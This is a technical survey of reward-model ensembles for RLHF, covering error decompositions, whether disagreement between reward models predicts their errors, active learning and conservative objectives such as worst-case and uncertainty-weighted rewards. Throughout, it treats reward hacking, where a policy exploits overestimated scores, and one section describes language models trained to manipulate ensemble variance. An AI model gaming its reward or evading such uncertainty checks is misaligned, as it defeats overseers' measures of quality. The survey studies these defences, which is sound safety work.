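(1/M) Σᵢ (rᵢ − s)² = (1/M) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)² + (r̄ − s)² + 2(r̄ − s) · (1/M) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

The last term is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

(r̄ − s)² = (1/M) Σᵢ (rᵢ − s)² − (1/M) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²

The squared error of an ensemble's mean score equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their scores. If the true reward is 5 and three members score the response 4, 5 and 9, their squared errors are 1, 0 and 16, with an average of 5.67. The mean score of 6 has a squared error of 1, which equals 5.67 minus the variance of 4.67.

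The mean therefore can't do worse than the average member, though it can do worse than the best one, which was exactly right here. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, warn that people often cite this result as the reason all ensembles work, when it holds only for squared error and a plain average. It can fail when the ensemble uses the minimum. If the true score is 5 and the members score 1, 5 and 9, the lowest score has a squared error of 16, while the members' average squared error is 10.7.

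The variance also contains no trace of shared error. Had all three members in the first example scored ten points higher, the variance would still be 4.67, but the squared error of the mean would be 121. More generally, if the members' errors average zero, each have variance v, and have a correlation of ρ with one another, the expected squared error of the mean is

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

If five ensemble members each have error variance v = 4, the error variance of their average is 0.8 when their errors are independent, 2.4 when the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, and 3.7 when ρ is 0.9. Adding members can never bring it below ρv. In *Wrong Together*, the simulators shared 58% of their error variance, and averaging more such simulators would not remove that share.

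Reward models learn from preferences rather than true scores, but a similar identity holds for their loss. If the ensemble averages its members' scores before applying the sigmoid, its loss equals the members' average loss minus the average KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and each member's. Wood and colleagues prove this for the cross-entropy loss, which includes the Bradley-Terry loss as a special case.

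Suppose the preferred response leads by 0 points under one ensemble member and 4 points under another. Their losses are 0.693 and 0.018, which average 0.356. The mean lead of 2 points has a loss of 0.127, and the difference of 0.229 measures diversity. If the rater had preferred the other response, the average loss would be 2.356 and the loss of the mean lead 2.127, so the difference would still be 0.229. The measure therefore needs no labels, and adding a constant to one member's scores for both responses doesn't change it.

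No equivalent exists for the accuracy of a vote. Wood and colleagues prove that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, no formula can give the benefit of diversity without using the labels. Suppose three members vote on three comparisons, and a different member is outvoted each time. If the outvoted member is always wrong, each member is right on two comparisons and the majority is right on all three. If the labels are reversed, each member is right on one comparison and the majority is right on none, even though the votes are the same.

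To judge how much voting can help, *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) divides the rate at which members disagree by their average error rate. Under its assumptions, voting can't help much if this ratio is well below 1, and with two possible answers a ratio of at least 1 guarantees an improvement. Reward models with 71% accuracy, like the T5 XL models on TL;DR, would have to disagree with each other on at least 29% of pairs to get that guarantee. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 41% of pairs, and a vote among five of them would be wrong only 15% of the time. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) notes that errors are rarely independent in practice.

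### When more diversity makes an ensemble worse

Since the variance enters the decomposition with a minus sign, it is tempting to make it as large as possible. But most ways of making members differ, such as giving each one less data, also make them individually worse. Here are three hypothetical ensembles of five:

| | Average member error | Variance across members | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
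| Original | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| More diverse, slightly worse members | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| More diverse, much worse members | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

The last ensemble is less accurate than the original, even though it has more than twice the variance, because its members' average error rose by 3.0 while the variance rose by only 2.6.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this trade-off with 574 ensembles of neural networks, most of them image classifiers. They added a term to the training loss that either rewarded or penalized differences between the members' predictions. Rewarding differences improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on 29%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of three-member ensembles fell from 71.5% to 70.2% when differences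 were rewarded most strongly. Penalizing differences left 74% of the large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

Abe and colleagues' explanation is that large networks are already confident and correct about most images. If three members all give the right class a probability of 99%, they can be made to differ only by making at least one of them less sure. If one drops to 60%, the average falls to 86%. Ideally, the extra diversity would affect only the images that the ensemble gets wrong, but those can't be identified in advance during training. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the members had become most diverse.

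Some diversity doesn't reduce member accuracy, for example when the members have different architectures but perform equally well. In a comparison of more than 1,000 ensembles, this kind of diversity brought slight gains, but choosing stronger members brought much larger ones, even though stronger networks made more similar predictions. Wood and colleagues saw the same pattern on handwritten digits, where ensembles of networks with 100 hidden units were less diverse but more accurate than ensembles of networks with 20.

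It is unclear how far this carries over to reward models. They are large networks, but their accuracy on held-out human preferences is around 70%, so encouraging diversity has far fewer confident, correct predictions to spoil than it does in an image classifier. Their scores are also unbounded, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues predicted that regression models, whose outputs are also unbounded, would escape the problem, and found that large regression ensembles can benefit from encouraging diversity. However, reward models learn from a classification loss, and none of these experiments combined that kind of loss with unbounded outputs.

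## When variance across reward models predicts error

A developer can measure the variance across reward models but can't observe their error directly. Low diversity makes the variance small, because errors that the models share don't contribute to it. Even a large variance helps predict error only if it is larger on responses that the ensemble scores inaccurately than on those it scores accurately.

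### Shared error and individual error

After removing constant offsets, write member i's score as

rᵢ(x, y) = s(x, y) + c(x, y) + uᵢ(x, y)

where s is the true reward, c is the error that all members share, and uᵢ is member i's individual error. Suppose that c and the uᵢ vary independently of one another around zero, and that each member's total error has a variance of 1. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, the shared error must have variance ρ, because it is all that the two have in common. The individual error has the remaining 1 − ρ.

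The true reward and the shared error both cancel when we subtract the mean score from a member's score, which leaves rᵢ − r̄ = uᵢ − ū, where ū is the average individual error. The average of (uᵢ − ū)² over the members equals the average of uᵢ² minus ū². Its expected value is (1 − ρ) − (1 − ρ)/M, so

expected variance across members = (1 − ρ)(M − 1)/M

The error of the mean score is c + ū. Averaging leaves the shared error untouched and divides the variance of the individual error by M, which is where the earlier formula comes from:

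expected squared error of the mean = ρ + (1 − ρ)/M

These add up to 1, as the ambiguity decomposition requires. For five members they give:

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Expected variance across members | Expected squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 makes the error 4.6 times as large but cuts the variance to a tenth of its original value. The ensemble with the largest error in the table also has the least disagreement among its members.

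*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives both formulas and shows how the remaining error affects best-of-n sampling. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the mean score overestimates the winning response by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the error variance of the mean score. With 64 samples, this limit is 1.3 points for ρ = 0 and 2.8 points for ρ = 0.9.

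They also prove that no calculation on the members' scores can recover the shared error, because adding any amount to the true reward and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every score unchanged. If five members all give a response 8 points, its true reward may be 8 with no shared error, or 3 with a shared error of 5.

Estimating ρ therefore requires an outside measure of quality, such as a gold reward model, which has errors of its own. Independent noise in the gold scores affects every member's apparent error equally, so it looks like shared error and raises the estimate. If ρ is really 0.5 and the noise has half the variance of a member's error, the estimate is 0.67. An error that the gold model shares with the members cancels out of the comparison and lowers the estimate. With that caveat, Afrin and Shihab's audit of real evaluator models found that a panel of four was equivalent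 to about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56, at which only a third of the error variance would show up as disagreement.

### Multiplying a small variance

Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance, and the developer chooses the multiple, so a small variance is arguably not a problem. At ρ = 0.9, for example, multiplying the variance of 0.08 by 11.5 gives the expected squared error of 0.92.

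This gets the average penalty right, but the penalty also has to be larger on the responses with larger errors, and multiplication can't change which responses have the higher variance. Suppose that an ensemble of five has a variance of 0.08 and a squared error of 0.92 on familiar responses. On unfamiliar responses each member's total error variance is four times as large, and the extra error can take several forms:

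| What happens on unfamiliar responses | Shared error variance | Individual error variance | Expected variance across members | Expected squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts of the error grow | 3.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 3.68 |
| Only the shared error grows | 3.90 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 3.92 |
| The shared error grows and the individual error shrinks | 3.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 3.96 |

In the first row, the variance is small but informative, and a multiplier of 11.5 gives the right expected error for both familiar and unfamiliar responses. In the second row, no multiplier helps because the variance is 0.08 everywhere. In the third row, a larger multiplier does harm because it adds twice as much penalty to the responses the ensemble scores accurately as to those it scores inaccurately. This could happen if all the members learned the same simple rule, such as "longer is better", and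 applied it most uniformly to very long answers.

A large variance can be uninformative too. If the members' errors were independent and normally distributed, with the same variance for every response, the spread of five scores would not predict the error of their mean, because the mean and variance of a normal sample are independent. So besides diversity, the individual errors must be larger on some responses than on others, and the shared error must be larger on roughly the same responses. Whether real reward models meet these conditions has to be tested.

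### An ensemble built on one pretrained model

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving wanted to use variance across reward models for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the comparisons that human raters label next. If the models disagree about a comparison, labelling it should add information that the existing data lack. This could save a lot of labelling time, since they estimate that labelling 100,000 comparisons of summaries at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

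They used small versions of DeepMind's Gopher language model, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a public dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They gave each ensemble member its own bootstrap sample by randomly counting each comparison either double or not at all, with equal probability and separately for each member. Each member therefore learned from about half the comparisons and shared about half of those with any other member.

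For the active learning test, they allowed the 417-million-parameter models 4,096 labels. Before each label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one of them by one of four rules:

- pick at random;
- pick the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%;
- choose a member at random and pick the comparison to which it gives the highest reward;
- pick the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities have the highest variance.

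Over five training seeds, no rule produced significantly more accurate reward models than picking at random. Gleave and Irving attributed the failure of the 50% rule to its tendency to select comparisons with no clear winner, where the rater's answer is mostly noise. Ensemble variance should have avoided this problem by separating the members' uncertainty from the randomness of the labels.

The failure could still have occurred because the variance was a poor guide to error, because the selection rule used it poorly, or because all the comparisons were about equally informative. To test directly whether the variance predicted error, they trained a reward model on all the human data and treated it as an oracle. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn at random from the oracle's predicted probabilities, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. They measured an ensemble's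 error on a comparison as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with 3 members and rose to 0.36 with 42. Since 0.36 squared is 0.13, Gleave and Irving conclude that the variance explains at most 13% of the variation in error (strictly, in its rank). Larger models did modestly better. Bootstrapping seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

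The same kind of ensemble gave well-calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among all the comparisons where it gives a response a 70% chance of winning, raters choose that response about 70% of the time. This is a property of averages. Suppose the true probability is 90% for half of those comparisons and 50% for the other half. Raters will choose the favoured response 70% of the time overall, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though every prediction is off by 20 percentage points. A developer deciding which scores to distrust needs a quantity that is higher for worse predictions, and good calibration doesn't provide one.

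The correlation of 0.36 is low, but even a perfect measure of uncertainty wouldn't reach 1, because high uncertainty makes a large error likely but not certain. Suppose half the responses in the first row of the table above are familiar and half are unfamiliar, and the errors are normally distributed. Someone who knew exactly which were which could predict the size of the error with a rank correlation of only about 0.35. The maximum correlation would be higher if uncertainty varied more between comparisons. We don't know how much it varied in this experiment, so we can't say how far the ensemble fell short of the maximum.

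The oracle learned from the same human data that the ensembles were meant to learn from, so the test can't detect any error that those data cause in every model.

Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble members are alike because they share a pretrained model. Finetuning needs few labels because each reward model stays close to the pretrained one, but this also keeps the members close to each other. They suggest pretraining several smaller language models instead, though they didn't compare their ensembles with separately pretrained ones. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that varying the pretraining seed makes reward models differ more than varying the finetuning seed does. This fits Gleave and Irving's conjecture but doesn't show that the extra variance is higher where the error is higher.

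*Wrong Together* offers some indirect evidence from its simulated users. For five of the six language models it tested, the spread of a model's repeated samples was barely better than chance at identifying that model's invalid estimates, with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.58. Disagreement between the models had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates. But the sampling spread pooled across all the models predicted errors in the ensemble's estimates as well as disagreement did (0.88 against 0.87). Some of the benefit may therefore come from consulting several models rather than from measuring how much they disagree.

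### Active learning with models trained from scratch

Active learning by disagreement had better results in games and simulated robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. They trained several networks from scratch as reward models, each on its own bootstrap sample of the comparisons. They generated many candidate pairs, had every network predict which clip people would prefer, and sent the raters the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

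*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) explains how to calculate this variance from votes. If a share p of the members prefers the first clip, the variance is p(1 − p), which is zero when they are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly. With three members, it can only be 0 or 0.22. Gleave and Irving instead used the variance of the predicted probabilities, which also reflects how strongly each member prefers one response.

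According to Gleave and Irving, disagreement sampling reduced the number of labels needed in around three quarters of the tasks that Christiano and colleagues tested. Christiano and colleagues themselves called it a crude approximation and said it made performance worse in some tasks. Later work on control problems was mostly favourable. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopted disagreement sampling because it had reliably produced the best policies in an earlier comparison of sampling methods.

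*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reports reward model accuracy on one simulated traffic task. Choosing comparisons by disagreement within an ensemble of seven small networks gave 82.9% accuracy after five rounds of questions and 88.1% after ten, while random choice gave 80.8% and 84.1%. A single network did at least as well (84.6% and 88.4%) when the researchers measured disagreement with dropout, switching off random units and comparing the resulting outputs. Separately trained members were evidently not essential in this task.

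Training from scratch may not explain the better results, because the robotics and text summary experiments differ in many other ways. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, for example, the policy kept producing new clips for people to compare. Gleave and Irving chose from a fixed set of summaries, and they acknowledge that newly generated pairs might have been more informative.

Other results with language models are mixed too:

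- *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) reports a large gain. A reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of the samples was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%.
- Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent gain over random choice when training policies of up to 7 billion parameters directly on comparisons of their own responses. They chose comparisons by the policy's randomness and the gap between the two responses' implied rewards, which made each round take about 20 times as long.
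- In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), two established selection methods did worse than random choice. They succeeded in finding good responses, but paired them with other good responses, so the comparisons contained too little difference in quality to learn from. Two methods that looked for clear differences did better.

Active learning can thus fail for reasons unrelated to an ensemble's diversity. Gleave and Irving's oracle test is the stronger evidence about the variance because it doesn't depend on a selection rule.

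### Whether thousands of members would be enough

The correlation rose with ensemble size, so Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of members might be enough. A hypermodel, a network that turns random noise into the weights of another network, could approximate such an ensemble with less compute.

In the shared-error model, adding ensemble members does little to expose the error. With ρ = 0.9, increasing the ensemble from 5 to 1,000 members raises the expected variance from 0.08 to 0.10 and lowers the squared error of the mean from 0.92 to 0.90.

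Extra members do make the variance estimate less noisy. If the individual errors are normally distributed, its standard error relative to the true value is √(2/(M − 1)), which is 100% with 3 members, 22% with 42 and 4% with 1,000. This alone could explain the rise in correlation from 0.25 to 0.36, but it also means that most of the possible gain is over by 42 members. Suppose that the true variance differs between comparisons with a standard deviation equal to its mean. With 42 members, noise then accounts for about 9% of the variation in the estimates. Removing all of it would raise a correlation of 0.36 only to about 0.38. (This calculation is for an ordinary correlation, but a rank correlation should behave similarly.)

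A huge ensemble would be more useful if disagreement came from a few rare members instead of being normally distributed. If only one member in a hundred correctly gives a bad response a low score, an ensemble of five will contain no such member 95% of the time, while an ensemble of 1,000 will contain about ten. Nobody has shown that reward models behave like this. The methods that would make thousands of members practical may also raise ρ. For instance, Gleave and Irving mention finetuning only a network's bias terms, which would probably keep the members even closer to the pretrained model.

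### Ensembles compared with other methods

An ensemble is only one way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* compares four methods:

- twenty small networks, called heads, on top of a frozen language model;
- eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head;
- one policy trained directly on preferences, from which the method derives rewards under 20 random dropout patterns;
- a single linear head with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty in its weights.

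The experiments used Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They also used versions of these models, with up to 8 billion parameters, that another team had trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The adapters and the dropout method took too much compute to run above 4 billion parameters. The researchers tuned each method on about 62,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, repeated the training on two other datasets with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested everything on RewardBench.

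Every method gives each response a score and an interval around it, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and C_T and C_F the numbers of those that are confident. The main score is

C_T / (T + 0.2F) − C_F / (F + 0.2T)

A model that gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident about 40 of its correct predictions and 5 of its mistakes, scores 0.34. If it were confident about 10 of its 20 mistakes, it would be confident equally often when right and when wrong, so its confidence would not help identify errors, but it would still score 0.20. A model with 90% accuracy and equally uninformative confidence would score 0.31. The score therefore depends on accuracy as well as the ability to flag errors.

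The Bayesian head did best in most settings but trailed the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting language model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better on a model already trained to judge responses. On an ordinary Qwen3 model, they did worse than the adapters and the dropout method, which also train the layers beneath the head.

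Shared error can explain this, since all the heads on a frozen network inherit its mistakes. A better starting network reduces that error, whatever its effect on the variance. The breakdown of the scores is consistent with this explanation, since the specialized models gave more correct predictions and more confident correct ones.

The methods differed little in calibration. For the two model sizes that *RewardUQ* examines in detail, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities was below 10 percentage points for every method. The bounds on those probabilities were off by less than 1 point on average, but this measure counts only bounds that are too narrow as errors, so an interval from 0 to 100% would have no error.

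*RewardUQ* leaves out policy training to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of reinforcement learning. Its results therefore apply to RewardBench's fixed responses, which differ from those a policy produces during optimization.

### Members trained on different prompts

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, tested whether variance predicts error, both on ordinary comparisons and on responses from trained policies. They trained five preference models, each on a separate set of prompts and with its own random seed. These models take two responses and directly predict the probability that a rater prefers the first. A language model acted as the oracle and supplied all the labels.

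On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the ensemble's agreement with the oracle fell steadily as variance rose, from 92.0% in the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance to 59.4% in the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen error had higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time. Variance is a useful but far from complete warning of error. The ensemble was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons, and only about a sixth of those errors were in the tenth with the highest variance.

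Some of the link between variance and error may reflect close calls rather than gaps in the models' knowledge. Predicted probabilities can vary widely only if their mean is near 50%. Their variance cannot exceed 0.0475 when the mean is 95%, compared with 0.25 when the mean is 50%. Mistakes are also most common on comparisons with probabilities near 50%, so a single model's confidence would predict some of the same errors. Gleave and Irving's oracle test is stricter here because it measures error against the oracle's probability rather than a single yes-or-no label.

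Formenti and colleagues then trained two language models against the ensemble. The first learned to write responses that kept the variance low, and the second, which saw each response, learned to write an alternative that raised it. Average variance rose from 0.0051 to 0.0139 on new prompts, and the share of comparisons above a set variance threshold rose from 10% before training to 33.7%.

After training, the ensemble reversed the oracle's preference in 29.7% of comparisons above the same variance threshold, down from roughly 44% before training. The overall error rate also fell, from 34.3% to 19.4%. A developer who had set a penalty using the original responses would have overestimated how often high variance meant a mistake. Formenti and colleagues also warn that ensemble members can agree on a wrong preference. Their threshold missed about half of the reversals on the trained models'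 responses.

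## Conservative objectives and how they use disagreement

Best-of-n sampling and PPO both need a single reward for each response, so a developer who trains several reward models has to combine their scores. Conservative objectives use a rule that lowers the reward of responses the models disagree about. This protects the policy from some errors but also steers it away from some good responses.

### Five ways to combine scores

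Let r₁, …, r_M be the members' scores for a response, r̄ their mean, and V their variance (dividing by M). Between them, Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues used five rules:

| Rule | Reward | Conservative? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | r̄ | No |
| Median | the middle score | No |
| Minimum (WCO) | minᵢ rᵢ | Yes |
| Mean minus variance (UWO) | r̄ − λV, with λ > 0 | Yes |
| Mean minus standard deviation | r̄ − √V | Yes |

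The median is less sensitive than the mean to a single member that badly overestimates a response, but it is also less sensitive to extreme low scores. If three members score a response 2 and the other two score it −10, the median is 2, even if the two low scores are right.

When the objective uses the minimum reward across the ensemble, a policy can exploit an overestimate only if every member overrates the same response. This rule has no parameters to tune, but a single member can give a good response a low reward by underrating it.

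UWO lets the developer choose how heavily disagreement counts by setting λ. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the developer would have to halve λ to keep the same ranking. Penalizing the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem, because the standard deviation doubles along with the scores.

Under UWO, a higher score from one member can also lower the reward. The reward changes with member i's score at a rate of (1 − 2λ(rᵢ − r̄))/M. With λ = 0.5, this rate is negative for any member whose score is more than one point above the mean.

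If all the ensemble members are identical, their mean, median and minimum are equal and their variance is zero, so every rule returns the score a single reward model would give.

### A worked example

Suppose five reward models score three responses to the same prompt. Response A is good. Response B is bad, but the first model scores it too high. Response C is also bad, and all five models score it too high.

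| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 6.0, 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 5.76 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimum (WCO) | 0.80 | −0.10 | 1.80 |
| UWO, λ = 0.5 | 0.99 | −1.68 | 1.99 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.86 | −1.20 | 1.86 |

Between A and B, the mean picks B and the other four rules pick A. UWO picks A for any λ above about 0.035, so λ doesn't need to be chosen carefully here.

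Once C is available, all five rules pick it. Each member scores C exactly one point higher than A, so C beats A by one point under every rule, for any value of λ.

### How correlated errors weaken the deduction

Suppose, as in the shared-error model, that each of five members has normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, and that any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ. The minimum is then on average 1.16 × √(1 − ρ) below the mean, because only the individual errors separate the members. The table compares the average deduction under each conservative rule with the typical (root mean square) error of the mean score:

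| ρ | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation | UWO, λ = 0.5 | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

As ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the error doubles, while the minimum's deduction falls by two thirds and UWO's by nine tenths. UWO's deduction falls more because it is proportional to the variance, while the minimum's is proportional to the standard deviation.

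A larger ensemble makes the minimum more conservative, but only slowly. With ρ = 0.9, an ensemble would need roughly 5,000 members for its minimum to deduct as much as the minimum of five independent members.

### Giving every model the same zero point

The minimum compares scores across ensemble members, so it can be unreliable when the members have different offsets C(x), which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine.

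Suppose training happened to leave the first member's scores 10 points lower on the prompt above. Its preferences are unchanged, but its scores for A and B are now −8.9 and −4.0. These are the lowest scores for both responses, so each response's minimum is the first member's score, and taking the minimum selects B, the response that member overrates.

The rules that use the variance also fail here. With the shifted scores, UWO gives A −8.81 and B −2.08, and the mean minus the standard deviation also ranks B higher. A's first score is now further from the other four than B's is, so A appears to cause more disagreement. The shift doesn't change the gap between the two means. The median still ranks A higher here, but it fails when the offsets are widely spaced. With five members at offsets of −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, the median would always be the third member's score.

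The regularizer that Eisenstein and colleagues use adds a penalty to the loss for each pair of responses:

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and η is a small positive number. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective that training maximizes, which would push the sum away from zero. The surrounding text makes clear that the aim is the reverse.)

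Let m be the midpoint of the two scores and d the gap between them. The first term depends only on d, and the penalty, 4ηm², depends only on m. Training can therefore move the midpoint to zero without changing the preference. A member that scores a pair 12 and 11 and another that scores it 2 and 1 would both end up at 0.5 and −0.5. If a prompt has several training pairs, the best C(x) makes their midpoints average zero. On new prompts, the members share a zero point only as far as this centering generalizes.

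Another convention is to make the average reward of a prompt's responses zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each trained policy implies a reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The method trains several policies and adjusts each one's implied reward by subtracting an average of it over the prompt's responses in another part of the data. It then takes a worst-case reward across the policies. Rejection sampling can draw responses from the resulting policy, so the method needs no further policy training.

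### Where a variance penalty comes from

Coste and colleagues chose λ by experiment. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a value for λ and shows how the mean, WCO and UWO are related.

They start from the usual KL-penalized objective. If the reward r is known, the best policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_init(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Now suppose the reward is uncertain and has a probability distribution p, which could simply give each member's score equal weight. The task is to find a single effective reward r̃ to use in place of r.

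One derivation is Bayesian. It introduces an imaginary event, "this response is optimal", whose probability is e^(r/β) after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Averaging over the uncertain reward gives the event a probability of E[e^(r/β)]. Bayes' rule, with the initial policy as the prior, then makes the new policy proportional to π_init(y | x) · E[e^(r/β)]. Matching this to the formula above gives

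r̃ = β log E[e^(r/β)]

The exponential gives extra weight to high possible rewards, so r̃ is never below the mean. Uncertainty makes a response more attractive, which is the opposite of what a conservative objective does.

The other derivation uses distributionally robust optimization, which prepares for the worst distribution within reach. An imaginary adversary replaces p with a distribution Q that makes the expected reward low, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p:

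r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

The adversary does best by choosing Q(r) ∝ p(r) · e^(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting this back gives

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

which is never above the mean. If p is a normal distribution with mean r̄ and variance V, the result is exactly r̄ − V/(2β), so UWO is the robust solution with λ = 1/(2β). The Bayesian derivation gives r̄ + V/(2β). A very large β makes any change too expensive for the adversary, and the robust reward becomes the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives WCO.

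UWO approximates the exact robust reward by treating ensemble scores as normally distributed, and the error can be large when they aren't. For response B with β = 1, the exact robust reward is 0.22, whereas UWO gives −1.68, well below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem in a made-up ensemble of ten, where eight members score a response high and two score it low. When β is small, the approximation falls below the lowest score, which no weighting of the members could produce. They still recommend it as a default, because a handful of members is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution.

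That illustration is their only numerical test, because they trained no reward models or policies. Their suggestion that UWO works because real ensembles have roughly symmetric scores is therefore a guess.

The recommended λ also depends on using the same β for the KL penalty and the adversary, which they do for simplicity. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in some PPO runs, which would imply λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they found best for best-of-n. With λ = 50, response A would lose its entire one-point score if the members' scores differed by a few tenths.

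Neither derivation shows that a developer should be pessimistic. A policy's expected reward depends only on each response's mean reward, so averaging over the uncertainty gives the mean rule. The deduction appears only because the second derivation assumes an adversary. The best argument for that assumption is that optimization behaves somewhat like an adversary, because it selects responses whose scores are too high.

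Selecting responses for their high scores can also justify a correction, even without an adversary. In the earlier toy case, each score is a true reward plus independent noise. If true rewards average zero, the best estimate of the true reward is half the score when reward and noise have equal variance, but only a fifth when the noise has four times the variance. The correction should therefore lower high scores more when they are more uncertain. In the noisier case, it would lower a score of 2 to 0.4 but raise a score of −2 to −0.4, whereas UWO would lower the −2 further.

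### Putting the variance into the KL penalty

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and use the variance to scale the KL penalty. Their variance-aware PPO maximizes

r̄(x, y) − βσ²(x, y) · log [π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)]

where σ² is the variance of the reward for that response. Making a response more likely is cheap where the reward models agree and expensive where they don't.

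They state that the best policy is proportional to π_init · exp(r̄/(βσ²)), which rewards a high ratio of score to variance. However, their proof divides the objective by σ², a step that works only if every response has the same variance. Solving the problem without that step gives

log [π*(y | x) / π_init(y | x)] = (r̄ − βσ² − μ) / (βσ²)

where μ is a number, different for each prompt, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The numerator contains the UWO reward with λ = β, and the denominator limits how much an uncertain score can change the policy. As the variance grows, the right-hand side approaches −1 whatever the score, so a very uncertain response keeps about 37% of its original probability. UWO would push that probability towards zero.

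Banerjee and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version that measures the policy's movement by squared distance. If the errors are normally distributed and independent across responses, with known variance, the variance-aware policy is no more likely than an ordinary one to end up worse than the starting policy. The independence assumption excludes systematic errors, such as overrating every long answer.

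Their test of an actual ensemble used ten heads on a frozen network, the same design as in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the new method, setting the KL penalties so that both groups moved about equally far from the starting policy. A separate reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward:

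| | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance between policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Policies worse than the starting point | 29% | 5% |

The difference in average reward was not statistically significant, so the benefit was more consistent results. A developer who trains only one policy may still value that. But the theory concerns errors that vary between reward models, and all 160 policies used the same ten heads, so the spread between policies must have come from randomness in policy training.

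The other six tests used larger policies (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion) but no ensemble. They used a commercial language model to estimate the range of ratings a diverse population would give a text for aesthetic value, on a scale up to 100. Training drew each reward at random from that range, and the tests treated the midpoint as the true reward. The errors were therefore independent with a known variance, as the theory assumes.

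The share of policies worse than the starting point fell in all six tests, in the best case from 36% to 7%. The three smallest reductions (48% to 41% once and 29% to 24% twice) could easily be due to chance with 80 policies per group, although the paper reports them as significant. Average reward again hardly changed.

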